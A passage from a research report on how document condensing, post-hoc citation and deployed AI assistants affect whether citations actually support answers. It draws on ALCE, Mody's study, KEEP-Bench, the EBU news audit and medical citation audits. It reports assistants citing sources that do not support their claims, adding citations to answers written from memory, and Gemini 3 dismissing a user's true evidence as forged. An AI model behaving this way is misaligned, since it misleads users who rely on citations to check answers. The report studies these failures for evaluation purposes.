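The comparison is also unequal because the summaries were shorter, which let Gao and colleagues supply more of them. Each model received summaries of up to ten passages, compared with five full passages for ChatGPT and three for Vicuna-13B. The top five passages contained only 56.8% of the expected ASQA answers, so the gain in correctness may come from the extra passages rather than the condensing.

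The extra passages probably don't explain the fall in ChatGPT's citation scores. When a version of ChatGPT that accepted longer inputs was given ten full passages instead of five, its citation precision fell only 1.5 points, from 76.5% to 75.0%, compared with 10.7 points with summaries. That comparison used a single run of each setting.

Extracting text instead of summarising it did not improve citation either. When ChatGPT extracted a short span from each passage, citation recall on ASQA was 65.3% and precision 57.4%, both lower than with summaries. The spans were not always exact copies, since the prompt also asked ChatGPT to replace unclear references such as pronouns.

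These results are for models from 2023, when ChatGPT could take in only about 4,000 tokens. Today's models can take in far more than ten 100-word passages, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, though the formulas are still in use.

### Citing the summary or its source

When a condenser merges several passages into one text, there are no passage numbers left to cite. Mody measured the consequences by scoring the same citations twice with a version of ALCE's formulas. The "emitted" score checks each statement against the condensed text that the reader saw, and the "grounded" score checks it against the original passages.

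The reader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 944 ASQA questions, each with five retrieved passages, and 976 questions from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The table gives the ASQA results with each condenser's output limited to a quarter of the original text's length. Correctness is again the share of expected short answers that the response contains.

| Text given to the reader | Text actually kept | Precision against condensed text | Precision against source | Correctness |
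|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Top-ranked text only (reranking) | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| LLMLingua-2, token pruning | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

With RECOMP's summaries, citation precision was 0.86 when citations were checked against the summaries but only 0.12 when they were checked against the source passages. Precision with full documents was 0.51, so a developer who checked only against the summaries would conclude that condensing had made citations much more reliable. The score against the summaries is likely high because the reader has little to do except repeat a short text. On QASPER, where the summaries averaged 60 tokens for papers of about 4,700, precision was 0.55 against the summaries and 0.06 against the source.

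Mody calls this "attribution laundering", where agreement with the condenser's text is mistaken for support from the original source. In one case, the reader was asked how many state parks Virginia has. It answered 34 and cited document 1, which did give that number. But document 1 was RECOMP's summary, which had no link to any retrieved passage. The number may well be in the retrieved passages, or the condenser may have supplied it from memory, and a user who follows the citation can't tell which.

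In another case, the reader answered that the documents did not mention the name it was looking for, and cited a summary containing the same claim. Checking that answer would require reading all the retrieved passages, which the citation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sentences copied word for word caused no such gap, because the condenser recorded where each came from. Tighter limits did reduce correctness, however.

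| Share of text kept | Precision against source | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 51% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 26% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 6% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

When the documents were condensed to 11% of their text, the citations were about as precise as with full documents, but the answers contained little more than half as many of the expected facts. Precision measures only the citations the reader wrote, so a vague or incomplete answer can score well.

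The summaries also differ in length under the same limit of a quarter. RECOMP writes summaries of almost the same length whatever the limit, and on QASPER it kept about 1.5% of the text even when allowed half. On ASQA it kept 8%, which is between the two shortest extractive settings, but its correctness was 0.29, well above their 0.15 and 0.19. RECOMP's summaries were thus more useful for answering and much harder to check. Mody did not ask the questions without documents, so it is unclear how many of the correct answers came from the reader's memory.

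### How the study looked for the missing sources

RECOMP and LLMLingua-2 kept no record of their sources in this test, so Mody had to search for them. For each piece of condensed text:

1. A program ranked the original sentences by how many words they shared with it.
2. An entailment model judged whether each of the top ten sentences, taken alone, supported the whole piece.
3. Every sentence with a score of at least 0.5 counted as a source.
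4. If no sentence passed, any citation of that piece received no credit.

The procedure can miss sentences that support a summary. For example, the earlier three-sentence report was summarized as "Torres's extra-time goal took the men's title from Argentina to Spain." One sentence gives the result, another the scorer and another the previous champions. Together they support the summary, but none does so alone, so the search would find no source for an accurate summary. The search can also miss a source that shares few words with the summary.

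The search found a source for 41% of RECOMP's text on ASQA, so a precision of 0.12 is lower than one might expect. If a source sentence supports the summary and the summary supports the answer, the source sentence should support the answer too. Precision should therefore have been about 0.35 (0.41 × 0.86) if the reader had cited all parts of the summaries equally often. Either the reader mostly cited text whose source the search had missed, or the entailment model gave inconsistent judgments.

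The judges in *EffComp* found that almost half of RECOMP's summaries on HotpotQA fully followed from the original documents, so the real share of supported citations on ASQA could be well above 0.12, though still far below 0.86.

LLMLingua-2's low score is partly due to how Mody set it up. The program only deletes tokens, so a developer could in principle record which passage each remaining token came from. Mody's setup didn't keep such a record, so the search had to match sentences with missing tokens to the complete originals.

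Mody varied the threshold in the third step from 0.3 to 0.8, which changed RECOMP's precision against the source only from 0.15 to 0.08. Mody then scored 100 questions from each set with a second entailment model, TRUE, which Gao and colleagues had used for ALCE. On ASQA, this gave RECOMP a precision of 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources found by the first model. Using TRUE to find the sources as well gave 0.14 against them. The gap between precision against the summaries and against the sources therefore does not depend on one entailment model.

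The exact sizes are less certain. On QASPER, the two models agreed on whether a sentence supported LLMLingua-2's text in only 50.3% of 1,000 cases. They also share some training data, so they may make some of the same mistakes. An error in the scoring program let it credit a citation even when the cited passages together failed to support the statement. Fixing this lowered precision with full documents from 0.56 to 0.51.

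No human checked the scores against the sources, and the study used only one 7-billion-parameter reader model and two English question sets. It is good evidence that scoring citations against summaries can be badly misleading, but it does not reliably estimate how many citations fail in other systems.

Li, Peng and Chen (2026) report a similar result in *Efficiency vs. Verifiability in Evidence-Aware RAG*. They tested Self-RAG, a model trained to retrieve passages and assess its own answers, on ASQA documents shortened either with LLMLingua-2 or by keeping only the beginning. According to Mody's summary, support for the citations fell more sharply than the quality of the answers. This adds evidence from a different reader, although both studies used ASQA and LLMLingua-2.

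### Whether the condensed text still holds the evidence

A search for sources can't distinguish evidence that the condenser lost from evidence that the search missed. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a list of the facts needed to answer each question. GPT-5.2 judges whether the condensed text still supports every fact on the list, and its judgments agreed with human ones 93% of the time. The test doesn't have a model answer the questions, so a model's memory can't hide missing facts.

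The 4,102 cases are deliberately difficult. Some questions contain a name that could refer to two things, and the condenser has to keep the evidence for both. Other questions depend on a fact that holds only under a stated condition. In the remaining cases, several views or rules matter equally, but some have many paragraphs of support and others have a single sentence. The first two kinds use invented names, so a condenser can't fill in missing evidence from memory.

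The table shows how often the condensed text kept all the necessary facts.

| Condenser | Two meanings | Condition | Uneven support, science | Uneven support, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, abstractive | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| EXIT, extractive | 3.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 29.3% | 15.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9% | 37.0% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8% | 70.0% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
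| Gemma-4-31B | 57.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 65.8% |

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, did best overall, at 66.8%. The documents averaged only about 3,100 tokens, far less than these general models can read at once, so context limits do not explain the losses. The general models had these failures even with instructions and worked examples for each kind of case.

The measure is strict because one missing fact counts as a failure. In 61% of the cases that all four tested Gemma models failed, the largest model had lost exactly one fact. Allowing longer summaries also helped. On questions with two meanings, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 33.3% at half the usual summary length to 71.4% at double the usual length, while the weakest model's score stayed at zero.

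The cases with conditions show how such a loss can create a false citation. Suppose an article reports that Torres will play in Spain's next match if he passes a fitness test. The condenser drops the condition, and the reader writes "Torres will play in Spain's next match", citing the condensed text. ALCE's formulas give this citation a perfect score if the scorer checks it against the condensed text, but no credit if the scorer checks it against the article. Copying sentences word for word makes them easy to trace, but their meaning can change without the surrounding sentences. EXIT copies whole sentences, yet it kept the required condition in only 25.1% of these cases.

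### Citations for answers from memory

Even when the original passage supports the cited claim, the model may have answered from memory and then added the citation, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

One of the ALCE experiments produced such citations on purpose. ChatGPT answered the questions without any documents, and a retriever then attached the closest passage to each statement. Although ChatGPT never received these passages, they fully supported 26.7% of its statements on ASQA, 15.5% on ELI5 and 10.0% on QAMPARI. Scoring only the finished answers would have given those citations full credit.

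Correctness scores did not show the difference either. On ASQA, ChatGPT scored 38.3% from memory and 40.4% with five passages. On ELI5, it scored 18.6% from memory and 12.0% with passages. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. They also found that answers from memory were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, which explains why the passages supported so few of them.

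A supporting passage may be enough for a user who only wants to verify a statement, whether the model took the statement from that passage or from memory. The source matters more once the documents change. If a model recalled "Spain" from memory and then cited the 2026 match report, it might still answer "Spain" after the next tournament, when the document library contains a report of a different winner.

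A conflict experiment can show whether the reader used a passage, but if the documents are condensed, the experiment must also test the condenser. If a researcher replaced "Spain" with "Portugal" in the match report, the condenser might restore "Spain" from memory, and a reader that answered "Spain" would then be following its context. Mody's scores measure only support, so they can't show how often either model relied on memory.

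### Keeping the link to the source

The most direct remedy is to give every source sentence an identifier before condensing and keep it with the sentence afterwards. The extractive condenser in Mody's study worked this way, and its citations needed no search. Keeping identifiers also reduces the compute needed for checking. On ASQA, the reader and the entailment model together processed an average of 389 tokens per question with selected sentences, compared with 1,169 with full documents.

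An identifier shows where a sentence came from but doesn't show whether the condenser should have kept it. In QASPER, people marked the paragraphs that contain the evidence for each answer. Mody compared these with the paragraphs from which the condenser took its sentences, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every missing or unnecessary paragraph. Extractive condensing scored only 0.18 at best, when it kept 5% of the text.

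Mody also tried to remove repetition without losing track of the sources. The method groups sentences that share at least half of their words, keeps the most relevant one from each group and attaches the identifiers of all of them. If three news reports state the same result in nearly the same words, the reader sees one sentence with three sources. Compared with ordinary extraction, this clearly raised precision in only one of eight settings, from 0.35 to 0.42 on QASPER with half the text. The method has a safeguard for negation, but word overlap alone would not separate "Spain won the 2023 final" from "Spain won the 2026 final".

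A system that needs rewritten text can condense each passage separately into an evidence card, a note of one or two sentences labeled with the passage's number, so that citing the card also cites the passage. ALCE's summaries were effectively evidence cards, and they are the best available test of this approach. On ASQA, they lowered ChatGPT's citation recall by about 5 points and its precision by about 11. In Mody's study, RECOMP's summaries, which were not linked to passages, lowered precision from 0.51 to 0.12. The two studies used different readers, condensers and entailment models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the passage numbers helped. But the results are consistent with the expectation that a condenser can rewrite text and still leave most citations checkable.

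Cards have two weaknesses. A condenser that processes one passage at a time may drop the fact that links that passage to another. A card's account of its passage can also be wrong. The number lets a user find such an error but doesn't prevent it.

### Checking against the original passages

In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT read summaries but could view the full text of up to three passages before writing each sentence. On ASQA, this raised citation recall from 68.9% to 73.4%, almost the level with full passages, and precision from 61.8% to 66.5%. But correctness fell from 43.3% to 39.1%, which removed the advantage summaries had over full passages. On the other two question sets, where the same procedure used extracted spans instead of summaries, citation recall fell slightly. Gao and colleagues suggest that models at the time were not good at working interactively, so newer models might do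 better.

A separate program can also check the citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question from full passages, then kept the one that scored highest on an automatic measure of citation recall. On ASQA, this raised citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and citation precision from 72.5% to 81.6%, while correctness hardly changed.

Part of that gain was an artefact of the scoring, because the same entailment model chose the answers and graded them. Answers that the model mistakenly scored too high were more likely to be chosen. In a smaller sample that people also graded, recall rose by 8.6 points by the model's grades but only 4.6 points, about half as much, by people's grades.

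When documents are condensed, the checking program has to compare answers with the original passages. Checking against the summaries would favor answers that repeat the condenser's errors. For RECOMP on ASQA, the entailment model rejected 17% of statements when Mody checked them against the summaries, and 88% when they were checked against the retrieved sources. A stricter rule that accepts only recorded links would reject all the statements, including the true ones, because RECOMP recorded no links. Checking afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the links during condensing.

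### Citing during or after writing

Most of these systems have the reader add citations as it writes. The alternative is to finish the answer first and then search for a passage that supports each statement. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compared the two approaches and found that citations added afterwards covered more of the answer, with competitive accuracy. Retrieving documents improved the citations more than the choice of approach did.

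In ALCE, by contrast, passages cited afterwards supported only 26.7% of ChatGPT's statements on ASQA, but ChatGPT had written those answers from memory. Gao and colleagues also attached citations to the answers of a much smaller model trained to answer ASQA questions from five retrieved passages. The cited passages supported 58.1% of its statements, although its answers were less correct than ChatGPT's. Citing afterwards seems to work much better when the model has used documents to answer, though the two models differ too much for a clean comparison. ChatGPT still did better when it cited as it wrote, with 73.6% of its statements supported.

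Citing afterwards is practical for condensed documents because the search can run over the original passages even if the condenser kept no links to them. But the search looks for passages that agree with the answer, so it can also find support for an outdated one. If the reader ignores the report of the 2026 final and answers "Argentina" from memory, the search may well attach a 2024 article that lists Argentina as the champions.

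## Observations of AI assistants in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents and knew what text the model received. A finished assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini decides whether to search, picks the pages and may condense them. An outside auditor usually sees only the answer and its links.

### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of these assistants in May and June 2025. The questions were based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without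 knowing which assistant had written them.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no links. Significant errors in facts or quotations affected 20%. The last column of the table leaves out misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
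|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual errors, so frequent sourcing problems don't imply equally frequent factual errors. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU suggests that the request to use the broadcaster's sources may have encouraged this.

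Journalists found significant factual errors in 464 answers. They recorded that 288 of these (62%) misreported content that the answer used or referred to from the journalists' own organisation. Some of these answers didn't link to the content. For example, Perplexity wrongly claimed that surrogacy was illegal in Czechia "according to Czech Radio", but didn't link to a specific Czech Radio page. The ratings can't show whether the model misread the broadcaster's content, received only part of it, or answered from memory and added the broadcaster's name.

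Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left office. A month after Portugal's 2025 legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result when asked who had won.

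Some outdated answers came from old web pages, even though they looked like they came from the model's memory. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. In another case, Gemini treated Donald Trump's return to office as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct, up-to-date information.

The judges were journalists at the organisations whose content the assistants were using, so they had a stake in the result. Project teams rechecked the significant problems the journalists reported, which should have removed some false alarms but would not have caught errors the journalists missed.

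The results are also old by the standards of these products. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. A BBC test of answers from December 2024 found significant problems in 51% of them, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the new study. However, some of the product versions had changed from paid to free between the two tests. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

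### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, using a program called SourceCheckup to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the program's results.

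Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵). Just over half of all responses were fully supported, so either many responses were short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them.

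A citation can also lead to a real and reputable source that does not support the claim. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant that retrieves medical literature. They confirmed no fabricated references, but they did not test whether the references supported the assistant's claims.

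*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports an audit of whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results, were correct and supported by the text they cited. The audit used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the cited text. Another 52% were right but contained at least one unsupported claim, which could be a detail the question didn't ask for.

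Webb also compared Gemini 3 with its predecessor on 158 questions. The share of answers that were right rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, a drop that a developer tracking only correctness would have missed.

The support figures are less certain than the correctness figures. Oumi, the company behind the audit, used its own detector to judge support, and the hand check that Webb describes covered only 25 accurate overviews. The detector compared each claim with the page fragment the link pointed to, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. Google said the study had "serious holes", as The Decoder reported, and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble ordinary searches.

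An unsupported but correct claim is not necessarily good evidence that Gemini answered from memory. Webb points out that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini received. The text may have included more of each page than the fragment, or pages that the overview did not list.

### Gemini 3 and the current date

In a few documented cases, a model disputed evidence because the evidence was newer than its training data. The best known case involves Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and the model responded firmly that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy gave it news articles, images and Google search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated material, and it listed supposed signs of forgery in the images.

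Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date and confirmed the headlines he had supplied, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The model had therefore rejected the evidence when he supplied it without search. This is close to an override and, although the claim here was true, it fits the *ClashEval* finding that models adopt a document's claim less often when it is further from what they had learned.

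The case can't show that evidence from a search tool is more persuasive than evidence from a user, because turning on search also brought in new pages and came after a long argument that may have affected the replies. The case is also one person's account of one conversation with a model that had not yet been released.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes similar behaviour in early 2026 with search turned on. Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War, but the reasoning shown to the user had described the search results, dated 2026, as possible satire or an alternate reality. Other questions produced reasoning about "simulated" results and hypothetical scenarios, though the post reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

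In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the user gave the model a draft of a nonfiction newsletter to edit, and the model's reasoning treated the recent events in it as fiction. A plausible explanation is that the training data was written before late 2025, so its texts about that period were mostly forecasts or stories. The displayed reasoning is a summary, so it is limited evidence of what determined the answer. In these two cases, unlike in Karpathy's, the model expressed doubt about the evidence but used it anyway.

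### Four possible causes of one outdated answer

On 28 May 2025, ChatGPT wrongly named Francis as the current leader of the Catholic Church in reply to a question in Swedish from the Finnish broadcaster Yle. It cited a page on Yle's website and the Wikipedia article about Yle. At least four failures could have produced this answer, which shows how hard it is to diagnose an error from outside the system.

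The model may have answered from memory without searching. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's responses to mental health questions, and ChatGPT may have written some of those without searching. The links in the pope answer suggest a search but don't prove one, because a model can write a link from memory or a program can attach it afterwards. The EBU study found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave links to pages that did not exist.

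The error may come from the page itself, if the search returned an article from before Francis's death. Memory can contribute, since a model with Francis as pope in its memory might search for his name and find mostly old pages about him. Language models also write some of the pages that assistants cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran 712 real queries on four assistants and classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such a page isn't necessarily wrong, but if the model that wrote it included an outdated fact from memory, an assistant that follows the page faithfully will repeat the error.

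A lossy summary may also have caused the error. The page may have reported Leo XIV's election and the condenser kept only the passage about Francis's career. Condensing can also affect answers to later questions in the same conversation if the assistant has replaced earlier messages or search results with a summary to free space. *Facts as First Class Objects* found heavy losses in such summaries. The audits of finished assistants did not record what was condensed, so they can't be used to estimate how often this causes errors.

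**Override.** The model may have received a clear statement that Leo XIV was pope and still answered "Francis".

Details in an answer sometimes indicate whether the assistant searched. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope, but added that he had died on 21 April 2025. He had died only five weeks earlier, so the date almost certainly came from a retrieved page rather than from training. But Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis, and the text that reached the model may not have mentioned a successor. The answer shows that Copilot failed to infer from the death that Francis was no longer pope, but not that it rejected a document naming Leo.

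### What logs would show

To separate the four causes, an investigator needs a record of each step between the question and the answer.

| Cause | Search record | Retrieved page | Text given to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No search before the answer | None | Only the question and any earlier conversation |
| Bad page | A search | Names Francis as pope, or omits Leo | Same as the page |
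| Lossy summary | A search | Names Leo as pope | Omits Leo or changes the statement |
| Override | A search | Names Leo as pope | Names Leo as pope |

The page has to be saved as it was at the time, because the website's owner may correct it before anyone investigates. The last column matters most because it is the only one that shows whether the summary left out the relevant information or the model had it and answered from memory anyway.

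Even the last row needs a further check. If the reader also received an older article naming Francis, it may have copied the name from there. The investigator could remove that article and rerun the prompt several times, because a model's answers can vary. Asking the question without any documents would then show whether "Francis" was the model's answer from memory.

Outsiders seldom have full records of what an assistant retrieved. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the pages in assistants' search logs with the pages the assistants cited, across 13,929 conversations. Some companies, particularly OpenAI, appeared to remove pages from the logs before releasing them. About 7% of the citations from GPT-4o models were to pages missing from the logs, either because of this filtering or because the model had cited a page from memory. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026)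 also warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete list of the pages an assistant retrieved. Even a complete list would not show which parts of each page the model received.

### Why final answers cannot give an override rate

The rate of override is a fraction:

override rate = answers from memory despite a contradicting context ÷ all answers where the context contradicted memory

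Auditors who see only final answers can't count how often the context contradicted the assistant's memory, or how often the assistant answered from memory anyway (an override). Suppose they find 30 outdated answers among 1,000. If the assistant had failed to search in all 30 cases, none were overrides. If all 30 were overrides, the override rate depends on how often the context contradicted memory. It would be 50% if that happened in 60 of the 1,000 cases, and 5% if it happened in 600.

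Some overrides also produce correct answers. If a model trained after the 2026 World Cup final receives a forged report that Portugal won and still answers "Spain", it has overridden its context, but an auditor will mark the answer as right.

An audit can at least set an upper limit on how often assistants make harmful errors by answering from memory instead of the documents. Journalists in the EBU study rated 17% of all answers as having significant factual errors, so at most 17% had a significant error with this cause. The true figure could be far lower, and even knowing it wouldn't show how often the assistants followed a document that disagreed with their memory. A company could estimate that from its own records by sampling prompts in which the two conflict. Outside researchers can supply conflicting documents through a developer interface, but this tests the model without the search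 and condensing that the finished product adds.
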